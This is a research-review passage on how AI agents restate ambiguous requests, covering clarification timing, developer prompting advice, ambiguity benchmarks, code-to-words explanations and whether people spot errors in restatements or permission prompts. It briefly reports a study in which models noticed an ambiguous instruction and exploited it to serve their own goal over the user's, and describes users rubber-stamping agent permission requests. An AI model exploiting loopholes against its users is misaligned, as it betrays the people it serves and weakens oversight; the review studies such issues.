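Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how the value of an answer depends on when the model receives it during a task (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026). They took 84 tasks that each lacked some information and supplied it at different points, whether or not the model would have asked for it. This separated the value of the information from the model's skill at asking. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded for two kinds of missing information: the goal (what the agent should produce) and the input (which data it should use).

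| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the short tasks of 6 to 20 actions, an agent that learned the goal after the first action or two (10% of the work) did nearly as well as one that knew it from the start. An agent that learned it halfway through lost most of the benefit. This supports settling the goal before the agent starts acting.

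Early answers usually seem better than late ones, but how quickly their value falls seems to depend on the task. Gulati and colleagues go further, saying that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task and that any answer in the second half is worse than none. Their code-repair results support neither claim, because late information still helped there. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. The samples are also small (18 combinations of task and model for goals in the short tasks), and chance probably explains why some code-repair agents did better with late information than with full instructions.

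In the same study, three models decided for themselves whether to ask, in 100 office-work sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work and Claude 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. These models are about a year old, so their rates are weak evidence of how often current models ask.

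Direct counts of wasted questions are hard to find. GPT-5.2 asked 89 questions and completed 3% of its sessions, while Claude asked 23 and completed 11%. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every session had something missing, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much. The models also differed in other ways that could explain their success rates. A separate study they cite, by Pu and colleagues, offers better evidence of waste, since GPT-5.2 gained less from each question than the other models did.

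### What developers advise

OpenAI has given developers advice that supports both restating a request and going ahead without confirmation. Its prompting guide for GPT-5 included a sample prompt telling the model to rephrase the user's goal before calling any tools. The company's short coding guide, *GPT-5 for Coding*, suggested telling the model not to ask people to confirm its assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". The model was to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it afterwards.

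The two suggestions are compatible, because a model can rephrase the goal and carry on without waiting, but they give the user very different chances to prevent a mistake. The argument for adjusting later is sound for most code, since developers can usually restore an earlier version, but it fails for a deleted database table with no backup. OpenAI's longer guide accounted for this by suggesting that a model check with the user at a lower level of doubt before making a payment or deleting a file than before running a search.

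OpenAI's later guide, *Using GPT-5.5*, recommends a shorter opening statement of one or two sentences that acknowledges the request and states the first step. The guide's stated aim is to make the model seem quicker to respond, and such a message may do little to reveal a misreading. "I'll clean up the customer table, starting by looking at its structure" would follow this advice, but it is as vague as the promise to tidy the table. The guide's sample prompt instructs the model to ask a question only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk.

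OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to stop and ask, even when users expect it to make reasonable assumptions. It suggests having the model do all the work it is already authorised to do before asking for approval, so that the user has something concrete to review. For example, the model would build a whole website and ask for approval only to publish it. The user can then make a better-informed decision, but if the model misread the goal, it will have wasted all the work of building the site.

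The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, comes close to the break-even rule. Its sample prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop and check with the user if the scope changes significantly, if it can't continue, if the user needs to make a decision, or before an irreversible or destructive action. Developers can also let the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, which greatly reduces the time lost waiting for a manager who is at lunch.

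Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* leaves more of this choice to the developer. It offers one sample prompt that makes Claude act on its best guess when the user's intent is unclear, and another that makes it give information and recommendations instead. A third prompt, written for Claude Opus 4.6, allows local, reversible actions but requires confirmation before actions such as deleting files or dropping database tables. The guide notes that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 may make its first tool call without saying what it is about to do, and advises developers to ask for an opening line that says so.

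For payments, Anthropic recommends a stricter rule, under which Claude prepares the request and a person releases the money. Because a prompt doesn't enforce anything, Anthropic also recommends that a person approve each call to any tool that can move money. The same reasoning applies to deletions, so a developer who wants a check before every deletion is safer building it into the software than relying on the model to judge when to stop.

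OpenAI and Anthropic know how their models behave in use, but these guides give recommendations and sample prompts without figures for how many misreadings each approach prevents. Both companies now treat reversibility as a main factor in whether a model should go ahead or stop, which is sensible even without those figures.

### Misreadings that appear only during the work

Even an accurate restatement can come too early. Suppose the model writes, "I will put the phone numbers in one format, remove stray spaces and keep every customer," and the manager approves. Halfway through, the model finds two rows with the same name and address but different orders. It treats them as one customer and merges them, but the accountants need both accounts for the audit. The manager couldn't have objected earlier because he or she didn't know that such rows existed. The restatement was accurate about everything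 that either of them had considered, and the misreading began only when these rows made "every customer" ambiguous.

So a restatement at the start comes early enough to catch a misreading that already exists, but too early to catch one that arises when the model reaches a case nobody foresaw. Such a misreading also differs from drift, where a model departs from a limit it restated correctly. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar writes in the company's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) that, however much people plan, the agent may find an edge case in the code that forces it to take a different approach. This is one practitioner's experience, but a check at the start probably can't prevent the problem entirely.

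The model can avoid some surprises by reading the relevant data before it restates the request. Reading the customer table doesn't alter it, and a model that has read it can write, "I found 212 pairs of rows that may be duplicates, and I will leave them as they are." The manager can then approve or correct a decision that wasn't apparent from the original request. Shihipar similarly asks Claude to start a plan with the decisions the user is most likely to change and to put routine work at the end.

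For the cases that remain, Shihipar's rule is that the model should choose the conservative option, record the departure from the plan and keep going. With the duplicate rows, the model would leave both in place and list them for the manager. This works when there is a conservative option that does no harm. If every option would destroy something, the model should stop and ask about that particular case, even though the manager has already approved the plan.

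## How to write a restatement that shows a misreading

A restatement can reveal a misreading only if a model that had understood the request differently would have written something else. The promise to tidy the customer table fails this test because it fits many plans. Naming the particular rows and actions would rule some of them out. But models often miss some of the ways to read an ambiguous request, and a restatement they write freely may not match what they then do. Some research systems avoid this mismatch by generating the restatement from the code that will run.

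### One request in five forms

Suppose again that the office manager wants only the formatting fixed, but the model takes "clean up the customer table" to mean removing customers who have stopped buying. The table has 12,000 customers. The model could restate the request in any of these ways.

| Form | What the model writes | Misreadings it would show | Misreadings it would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
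| Near-verbatim repetition | "You want me to clean up the customer table." | The wrong table, such as the supplier table | Any misreading of "clean up" |
| Paraphrase | "I will remove outdated entries from the customer table." | A plan to remove something when the manager wants nothing removed | Whether "entries" means old customers or old phone numbers |
| List of assumptions | "I assume that dates are in day-month order and that nobody else is editing the table." | Wrong guesses on points the model knows are open | Anything the model takes for granted |
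| Plan of steps | "1. Find customers with no order in two years. 2. Delete them." | Wrong, missing or extra actions | A wrong purpose, and what a step does to unusual rows |
| Worked example or predicted result | "Harbour Books, which last ordered in 2023, will be gone. The table will shrink from 12,000 customers to 7,900." | Any misreading that changes this example or the total | Misreadings that affect only other rows, or only the formatting |

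The list of assumptions is the most misleading of these because even a long, careful list can leave out the assumption that matters, which the model failed to identify.

A plan of steps works well here because "delete them" is fairly unambiguous. A step such as "merge duplicates" would work less well because it doesn't say what counts as a duplicate. A plan can also fit more than one purpose, as an order to hold a bridge can.

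The predicted total can reveal a misreading even when the model has no doubts. If the model plans to delete customers, the total will fall, whether or not the model considered that deletion might be wrong. But a total of 12,000 before and after would not reveal that the model was about to put every phone number in the wrong country's format. A plan and an example together can reveal more misreadings than either can alone.

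### Why the ambiguous word has to go

A restatement that keeps the ambiguous word reveals nothing about how the model understood it. This follows from the ordinary rule for weighing evidence:

odds of a misreading afterwards = odds before × P(sentence | misreading) ÷ P(sentence | correct reading)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has misread the request. If it is equally likely to write "I will clean up the records in the customer table" whether or not it has misread the request, the restatement is no evidence either way, and the chance of a misreading is still 30% when the manager approves it.

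Now suppose the model writes, "I will put the phone numbers in one format and delete nobody." As an invented example, a model that read the request correctly might write this half the time, and a model that plans to delete customers might write it one time in 50. The odds that the model plans to delete customers then fall from 30:70 to about 1.2:70, a chance of under 2%. If it does plan to delete them, it will probably write something else, and the manager can object to that.

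To show a misreading, a restatement has to use narrower words than the request. Replacing "clean up" with "tidy" doesn't help, because "tidy" is just as ambiguous. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is a nightclub. Someone who had met at a sports club would accept the first sentence and object to the second. A perfect paraphrase of a request would keep its ambiguity, so it would be useless as a check.

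### Whether models can put an ambiguity into words

A model that replaces an ambiguous word with a narrower one has settled on one meaning, but it can warn the user that there was a choice only if it knows the other meanings too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested whether models recognize different meanings with AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 pairs of sentences. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous, meaning that the relation between the two sentences depends on how they are read. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each has a different spouse.

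The models had to write out the possible readings of each example. On a sample of 50 examples, human judges accepted GPT-4's answers 32% of the time. Linguistics students had written the collection's own readings, and the researchers had checked them. By a similar standard, judges agreed with those readings for 89.7% of examples.

People were much better at recognising readings than GPT-4 was at producing them. They accepted correct readings as possible 96.7% of the time, but they also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Spelling out the readings also settled most disagreements. Nine people split five to four over whether the sentence about John and Anna contradicted the claim, but all nine agreed that it did once the sentence said "married to each other". These people were judging what a sentence could mean, which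 is easier than noticing that a model has misunderstood your own request.

Models often just repeated the ambiguous sentence and added a consequence. For example, ChatGPT restated a sentence about a man who ignores his mother's advice "to follow his own dreams" and added that he therefore does, or does not, follow them. Liu's group count this against the models because it doesn't identify the source of the ambiguity. It may be good enough for a restatement, because a manager who reads "I will clean up the table, so 4,100 customers will disappear" can see the misreading without an analysis of the word "clean".

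Later results are mixed. *Trick or Neat* (2025) asked four open models whether sentences were ambiguous. On grammatical ambiguities, their average accuracy ranged from 27% to 49%. Qwen-2.5 scored from 31% to 62% depending on the wording of the answers, which suggests it was reacting partly to the form of the question.

Database questions are a stricter test, because researchers can run the query for each reading and compare the results. In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), Saparina and Lapata give the example of a request to "return the rating of each hotel", where the rating could mean stars, guest reviews or both. They had Llama 3.1 8B list every reading of such questions, and a second model turn each reading into a query. On the harder of two collections, this produced at least one valid query for 81.9% of the questions but the full set for only 16.9%. Asking the model to correct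 its own list cut the share with a full set to 5.9%, because it threw out valid readings.

A larger model and extra reasoning didn't solve the problem. A later study by the same researchers, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), tested the far larger Qwen3 235B on a subset of that collection. In one question, the budget in "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model covered every reading for 18.3% of the questions, and its reasoning version did so for 12.2%.

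Saparina and Lapata trained a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters by rewarding it for covering all valid answers to ambiguous questions and for avoiding extra answers to clear ones. The training data needed only a set of correct answers for each question, not written-out readings. The model's score rose from 3.8% to 74.1%, and it scored 49.1% on a collection it had not trained on. On clear questions about short passages of text, only 40.7% of its answers were correct, mostly because it added readings nobody intended. Some of the readings it wrote for database questions were vague paraphrases of the question.

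A model may also recognise an ambiguity without mentioning it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction. The stronger models explicitly identified the ambiguity and used it to serve their own goal instead of the user's. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them. So a restatement that mentions no other readings is weak evidence that the model saw none, and asking for them directly may bring out more.

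Pressing a model to raise more points doesn't guarantee useful ones. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models resolved ambiguous questions by talking to a simulated user. On one set of questions, a strategy of seeking clarification cut the average number of incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28. But it also raised the average number of repeated clarification requests from 0.12 to 1.83 and of irrelevant ones from 0.02 to 0.91, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%.

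Most of these models are well behind current ones, which are probably better at listing the possible readings of a request. Listing every reading would still be a poor way to restate a request, because the ambiguous questions in *Knowing but Not Showing* had about 4.3 readings each, and few managers would study four versions of a request before a routine job.

### Turning spreadsheet code back into words

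A system doesn't need to identify every reading of a request if it can show the user the one it used. In *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), Liu, Sarkar and colleagues built a spreadsheet tool that turned a user's request into Python code, ran it, and then translated the code into numbered steps in English. A program produced the steps by analysing the code, so the language model had no part in wording them. Users never saw the code, but they could edit the steps and run them again.

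In one example, a user with a list of astronauts and their missions asks for the average mission length, and some of the results are blank. The steps show that the system divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for space shuttle flights, appeared in the list of missions. Anyone who had flown only on other spacecraft therefore got no answer. The user changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one. A paraphrase such as "divide total hours by number of missions" would have hidden the mistake.

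The researchers gave the tool to 12 people and gave another 12 a version with advice on writing good requests, such as breaking the task into parts, instead of the translated steps. Everyone finished all three tasks. The group with the translated steps took about 33 minutes and the other group about 28, but this difference could be due to chance, and the number of attempts didn't differ significantly either. The study therefore gives no evidence that the steps reduced errors, though it could hardly have shown a reduction when everyone completed the tasks.

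It did find that users who could see the steps were better at recognising when a wrong answer was partly right and building on it. One task asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the system sometimes counted the games played there instead. One participant recalled seeing at once that it had picked the "Host City" column, and redirected it to the column of winners.

### Editing the explanation of a database query

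Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, found a clearer benefit. Their system, STEPS, explains queries written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It splits a query into parts, puts them in the order the database will run them, and translates each into English by fixed rules. For instance, "SELECT" becomes "Return". If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it, and the system changes only that part of the query.

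The study compared STEPS with two older tools, MISP and DIY. MISP asks yes-or-no questions about which columns to use, and DIY lets people correct a query from drop-down menus. Each of the 24 participants used all three tools, with ten minutes and eight tasks per tool.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
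| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |

Ten of the participants had never used SQL, and they did about as well with STEPS as the experts did. That matters for the office manager, who can't read SQL either. But STEPS differed from the other tools both in explaining the query and in letting people rewrite the explanation, so we can't tell from the study how much each difference contributed.

Tian and colleagues also simulated a user who spots every error and describes the correction perfectly. This raised accuracy from 57.6%, for the query-writing model alone, to 97.9%, while real users reached 86%. Some of that gap probably comes from errors people missed, but they also worked under time pressure and had to phrase the original questions themselves. They sometimes overlooked that two tables had a column with the same name, so even a corrected step could be ambiguous.

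An explanation in words alone can be hard to check when a query uses several tables. *SQLucid* (2024), which builds on STEPS, tested the earlier system with three people and found that they had to keep searching the database for the columns the explanation mentioned. SQLucid therefore links the explanation to the data. Both systems handle only queries that read data, so they show that people can correct an explanation, but not how carefully people would read one before a deletion.

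### Showing a test instead of a description

Programmers can check a model's understanding with a test, which pairs an input with the correct output. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues consider a request for a function that accepts lowercase letters "joined with an underscore". A model might write code that accepts "aa_bb_cc", although the user wanted exactly two groups of letters. With their system, TiCoder, the user says whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc", and a "no" eliminates every candidate program that accepts it.

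The system chooses the test that best divides the candidate programs. It runs each test on all of them and calculates

score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

where the two groups are the programs that pass and the programs that fail. If two programs pass and three fail, the score is 2/3, and either answer will eliminate at least two. If all five pass, the score is 0, since they all agree on that case and confirming it would separate none of them.

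Fifteen programmers each tried three versions of the system. They had to pick the correct program from a set of suggestions, or say that none was correct. They were right 40% of the time with no tests, 84% when they judged whether a test shown by the system was correct, and 64% when they had to supply the test's output themselves. The 64% was not significantly better than the result with no tests. The versions with tests took no longer on average.

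The two versions with tests failed in different ways. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that if the system had shown 3, some people might have accepted that too. But on another task, all the participants rejected two tests with wrong outputs. Approving a test with a wrong output eliminates every correct program.

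None of these studies measured how often people noticed misreadings; they counted correct final answers. They also used models from 2023 or earlier, which made mistakes that current models would avoid. The age of the models affects how often there is something to correct more than whether people can understand an explanation or a test.

### Why the restatement should come from what will run

When a model writes a restatement and a query separately, the two may not match. Saparina and Lapata asked people whether each interpretation written by their trained model explained the answer paired with it. It did in 91.7% of judgements for database questions and 90.0% for questions about texts. In the rest, a user could approve the restatement and get something else. Even a correct restatement can lead to a wrong query. When the researchers gave their query-writing model interpretations written by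 people, it produced the right queries for every interpretation of a question only 49% of the time.

The spreadsheet tool and STEPS avoid this by having the model write the code or query first, then using fixed rules to turn it into words. If the model has misunderstood the request, the mistake appears in the description. TiCoder also avoids the problem, by running its candidate programs on the test the user approves. If a language model translated the query instead of fixed rules, it could make errors of its own, but it would at least be describing the actual query.

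Once the user approves a restatement, the system has to run the code that the restatement describes. An agent that writes a new query from the restatement instead loses much of the benefit of having it approved. When Liu, Sarkar and colleagues fed their translated steps back into the code-writing model, the new code gave the same output only about 85% of the time. The steps described the original code faithfully but were loose enough for the model to produce code that behaved differently.

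A restatement that translates a query omits any effect the query doesn't state. For example, some databases automatically delete a customer's orders along with the customer, even if the query refers only to the customer. Running the query on a copy of the database and counting the deleted records would reveal these deletions and supply the predicted total without relying on the model's estimate.

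### When the user can't read the formal version

Some systems show the user both the sentence and the formal statement behind it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for exploring arguments, such as those in a court case about who owned a baseball. A user describes a new rule in plain English, and a language model proposes a formal version. Software checks that the proposal is well formed, then displays it in symbols and as an "if … then normally …" sentence. The rule takes effect only when the user applies it.

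Templates produce the sentence from the symbols, so its structure always matches the rule, but its vocabulary is less reliable. Each symbol has a description in a glossary, and when a rule needs a new symbol, the language model writes the description. If the description is misleading, the sentence will be too. A second call to a model checks for such problems, but its warnings don't block the rule. Bowers and colleagues describe the tool but don't test it on users.

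Someone who reads the symbols can check the sentence against them. Someone who can't has only the sentence, and the line of symbols beside it may make it seem better checked than it is. Suppose the office manager's model shows this query:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2024-12-05'`

Fixed rules would translate the SQL as "Delete every customer whose last order was before 5 December 2024." This leaves out people who signed up and never ordered anything, because their last-order date is empty and SQL doesn't treat an empty value as earlier than any date. A database specialist would probably know this, but the manager might assume those people are included and couldn't tell otherwise from either the SQL or the translation.

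An example such as "Anna Weber, who has never placed an order, will stay" could reveal the difference without requiring the manager to read SQL. Before a user suspends an existing rule, ABDA-NL similarly shows which conclusions would change. For people who can't read the formal version, consequences like these are probably a better check than the symbols.

### A short template

These findings suggest a restatement with five parts. The model that misunderstood the opening request would fill them in as follows.

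| Part | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | You want a table that contains only customers who still buy from you. |
| What will change | I will permanently delete 4,100 customers whose last order was before 5 December 2024. |
| What will stay as it is | The other 7,900 customers, including the way their phone numbers are written. |
| Assumptions | Nobody needs the deleted accounts for tax, refunds or an audit. |
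| A case that separates the likely readings | Harbour Books last ordered in 2023, and its phone number contains stray spaces. I will delete it. If you only want the formatting fixed, I should keep it and correct the number. |

The manager now has several chances to notice the problem. The restatement includes the goal because people can agree on a plan and still differ about its purpose, as happened in the battalion experiment. The line about changes should come from the query itself, and the numbers from a trial run on a copy. Controllers seldom corrected read-backs that left something out, so a manager may well overlook that a plan never mentions phone numbers. The line about what stays the same is there because a manager is less likely to overlook a statement that their format won't change.

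The assumption about the audit is the least reliable line because it appears only if the model identifies it. Asking the model who might still need what it is about to delete should help.

TiCoder's scoring rule helps in choosing the case. An active customer with a tidy phone number would be useless, because both readings leave that row alone. Harbour Books works because one reading deletes its row and the other corrects its phone number. The model also gives both outcomes, because a hurried manager might accept its prediction if it gave only that. Fakhoury and colleagues had the same worry about users accepting wrong tests.

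If the manager objects, the model should fill in the template again, as a clinician checks again after correcting a patient. It would now write that all 12,000 customers will stay and that Harbour Books will lose only the stray spaces in its phone number.

The template combines features that researchers tested separately, so its effect as a whole is unknown. It takes perhaps half a minute to read, so the line about what will change is enough for an edit that the manager can undo.

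## Whether people notice errors in a restatement

A restatement that mentions Harbour Books gives the office manager a good chance to object, but only if the manager reads it and compares it with what they wanted. Few experiments have tested whether people do this. In the closest ones, most people let errors through. About one in six distrusted a plan that was certain to fail, and about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. Those errors were not misreadings of the person's own request, so the results give reason to worry that people would miss such misreadings, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

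### Hearing a garbled paraphrase

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment with simulated voice assistants, in which Bickmore and colleagues had 32 adults read four medical questions aloud, each to a different assistant operated by a researcher. The assistant first paraphrased the question, well or badly, and then gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful. The bad paraphrases came from real mistakes by Siri. For instance, one question was about headache remedies for someone with asthma who takes a blood thinner, and the bad paraphrase included "you have a bad smell and you're taking a blood planning".

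Participants then said they would follow the advice in 33 of the 64 trials with a good paraphrase (52%) and in 21 of the 64 with a garbled one (33%). They wanted to look for more information in 26 of the trials with a garbled paraphrase and in 17 of those with a good one.

People did notice that something was wrong. They rated the assistant's understanding at a median of 6.5 out of 7 after a good paraphrase and 4 after a garbled, nearly nonsensical one. But 4 meant "not sure", so at least half the ratings after a garbled paraphrase were "not sure" or better. Even when people rated its understanding below 4, they would still have taken its advice in 11 of 47 trials. One possible reason is that the advice fitted the question. After garbling the question about headaches, the assistant still listed painkillers, so a listener could conclude that it had got the gist.

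Nobody in the experiment heard the advice without a paraphrase, so it can't show whether good paraphrases raised acceptance or garbled ones lowered it. Participants read from a script and had no chance to correct the assistant. The errors were also far cruder than a language model's would be, since a model that misreads "clean up the customer table" will describe the wrong job in fluent English.

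The main result is statistically shaky too. The paper reports a chi-squared value of 3.1 with one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.04, but the p-value for that result should be about 0.08, or 0.04 if the test was one-sided. It's reasonable to believe that garbled paraphrases made people more cautious, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Trust gained from being paraphrased

The good paraphrases also did some harm. In the headache task, the assistant correctly repeated that the person was taking a blood thinner, then listed aspirin among the painkillers, though taking the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. The paraphrase showed that the assistant had registered the blood thinner, but not that it had considered the risk of combining it with other drugs.

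Some participants took a good paraphrase as a sign that they could trust the assistant's answer. One said of the paraphrase, "The trust comes right there." Another felt that the assistant had understood the full scope of the question and so could answer it. When participants chose an assistant for future questions about medicines, 25 of the 32 picked one that had paraphrased well, although all four assistants had given harmful advice. Bickmore's group warns that showing understanding can lead to misplaced trust. An office manager who has just read an accurate restatement may likewise check the finished table less carefully.

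Two newer studies are consistent with this but don't prove it. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that language models paraphrased the other person in 95–100% of their replies to people seeking emotional support. Readers rated the models' replies as more empathic than human ones. But the human writers hired for one of the comparisons paraphrased in 91% of their replies, so paraphrasing alone probably doesn't explain the higher ratings.

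For *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people use a voice assistant in a mock-up car. The assistant either stayed silent until it finished or announced its planned steps and interim results. The announcements made it seem much faster and somewhat more trustworthy. The study did not measure whether people could tell when the assistant was wrong, and a restatement that raises trust equally in good and bad plans does not help people notice errors.

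### Confirmation in older telephone systems

Designers of spoken dialogue systems faced a similar problem decades ago, when computers often misheard callers, and they used two main kinds of confirmation. In an explicit confirmation, the system asks only whether it is right: "You want to fly to Boston, is that right?" In an implicit confirmation, it assumes Boston is right and asks the next question: "When do you want to fly to Boston?" Developers still have to choose between waiting for approval and stating an assumption while carrying on.

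Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 120 calls that 20 people made to two Dutch train timetable systems. The table shows how callers responded when a confirmation contained an error.

| Response to an error | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct information | 72.6% | 92.3% |
| Said "no" or similar | 56.6% | 15.4% |
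| Said nothing | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Average length | 3.4 words | 7.1 words |

The higher correction rate for implicit confirmations doesn't mean callers noticed more errors. A caller who hears "So you want to travel to Utrecht?" can just say "no", but one who hears "On what day do you want to travel to Utrecht?" has to reject the assumption and name the right station. Krahmer's group also excluded from these figures the cases in which callers accepted a wrong result, which matter most for a catch rate. The sample was also small, with only 29 implicit confirmations containing an error.

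Explicit confirmation takes an extra exchange every time, even when the system is right. Implicit confirmation saves that exchange but makes errors harder to correct. When one caller wanted to go to Reuver, the system asked about travelling to Winsum. The caller repeated the destination, and the system then asked about Utrecht.

Krahmer and colleagues suggested starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation at the first sign of trouble. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) similarly found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when nothing went wrong, but explicit confirmation when there was an error. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of such systems, warns that users may not notice an error in an implicit confirmation, may be unsure how to correct it, or may be reluctant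 to try. It recommends explicit confirmation before any action the system can't undo.

Even when people explicitly confirm a restatement, they can be wrong. In *Examining the Effects of Rephrasing User Input*, a small study by Tsourakis, Lisowska and colleagues, seven people asked a calendar system spoken questions and then confirmed or rejected the text it displayed. This was either the words it had recognised or a more specific paraphrase. For example, "Is there a meeting on Friday morning?" became a question about a meeting between 06:00 and 12:00 on a particular date. At first, people took an average of 5.8 seconds to judge a paraphrase and 4.3 seconds to judge the recognised words, falling to 4.8 and 3.6 seconds with practice. Although they had only one short line to read and nothing else to do, around 10% of their judgements were wrong, mostly because they rejected something correct.

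Some designers therefore stopped treating the user's answer as final. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) had a system treat each reply to a confirmation question as further evidence about what the user wanted. This worked significantly better than the rules most systems used at the time. An agent could similarly give little weight to an approval that arrives before anyone could have read the restatement.

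### Reviewing an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can judge a plan before an agent carries it out. They had 248 people work on six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote a step-by-step plan and then followed it in a simulation. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene while the agent worked.

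| Task | Plan | People who distrusted it | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Good | 6% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 13% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Good | 19% | 6% |

Distrust was low throughout and had little to do with whether the plan worked. More people distrusted the credit card plan, which usually worked, than the currency plan, which never did. The currency request was to buy 10,000 euros and to sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this rule, but an ordinary user might well overlook this kind of technical flaw.

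He and colleagues report that people judged the flawed plans correctly only 3–27% of the time, depending on the task and on how much they could intervene. This measure is somewhat harsh because it counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, even though people who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about the result. The currency plan is the fairer test. Among people who couldn't edit it, 11% distrusted it in one group and 20% in another.

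Letting people edit the plans didn't make them better at judging which plans to trust. Most of those who could edit did so at least once, but they judged correctly about half the time, the same as everyone else. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to 10–13%. It also made all three good plans slightly worse and increased the mental effort people reported.

The error in the trip task is the closest to a misreading of the request. The plan was good, but while carrying it out the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check and correct each action got the right result in about 23% of runs, compared with about 5% for those who couldn't. Even those who could check usually ended up with the wrong trip, although they had the request to compare it with.

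GPT-3.5-turbo is very old now, and current agents would avoid most of these mistakes. The participants were also doing somebody else's tasks for a small bonus, whereas an office manager has more reason to care about the customer table but usually less time to study a plan for it.

### Approving permission requests

Coding agents provide far more data, because many of them ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

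Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through that many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of them were working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why an automated check would replace most of these requests. Still, testers refused so few of the dangerous commands that these objections are unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

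Errors in a restatement may be harder to catch than dangerous commands in a permission request, because a developer can see that a command is dangerous without remembering the task but can spot a misreading only by comparing the restatement with their own intent. On the other hand, a restatement comes only once per job and uses ordinary language, which may make its errors easier to catch. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage more with plans than with permission requests. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one because they changed their minds. Calculating the share of misreadings that users catch would require counting the misreadings in both rejected and approved plans.

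The benefit of a restatement depends heavily on how often people notice the errors in it. The earlier illustration assumed that people notice half of the misreadings a restatement reveals, in which case the check corrects 36 of every 100 misreadings. If people noticed only 15%, it would correct about 11 (0.8 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.108).

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report by The Decoder on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the share at over 40% for people who have used the agent for about 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving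 each step to watching and stepping in, rather than become careless. That works for code they can restore, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already done something that can't be undone.

### Why errors get past people

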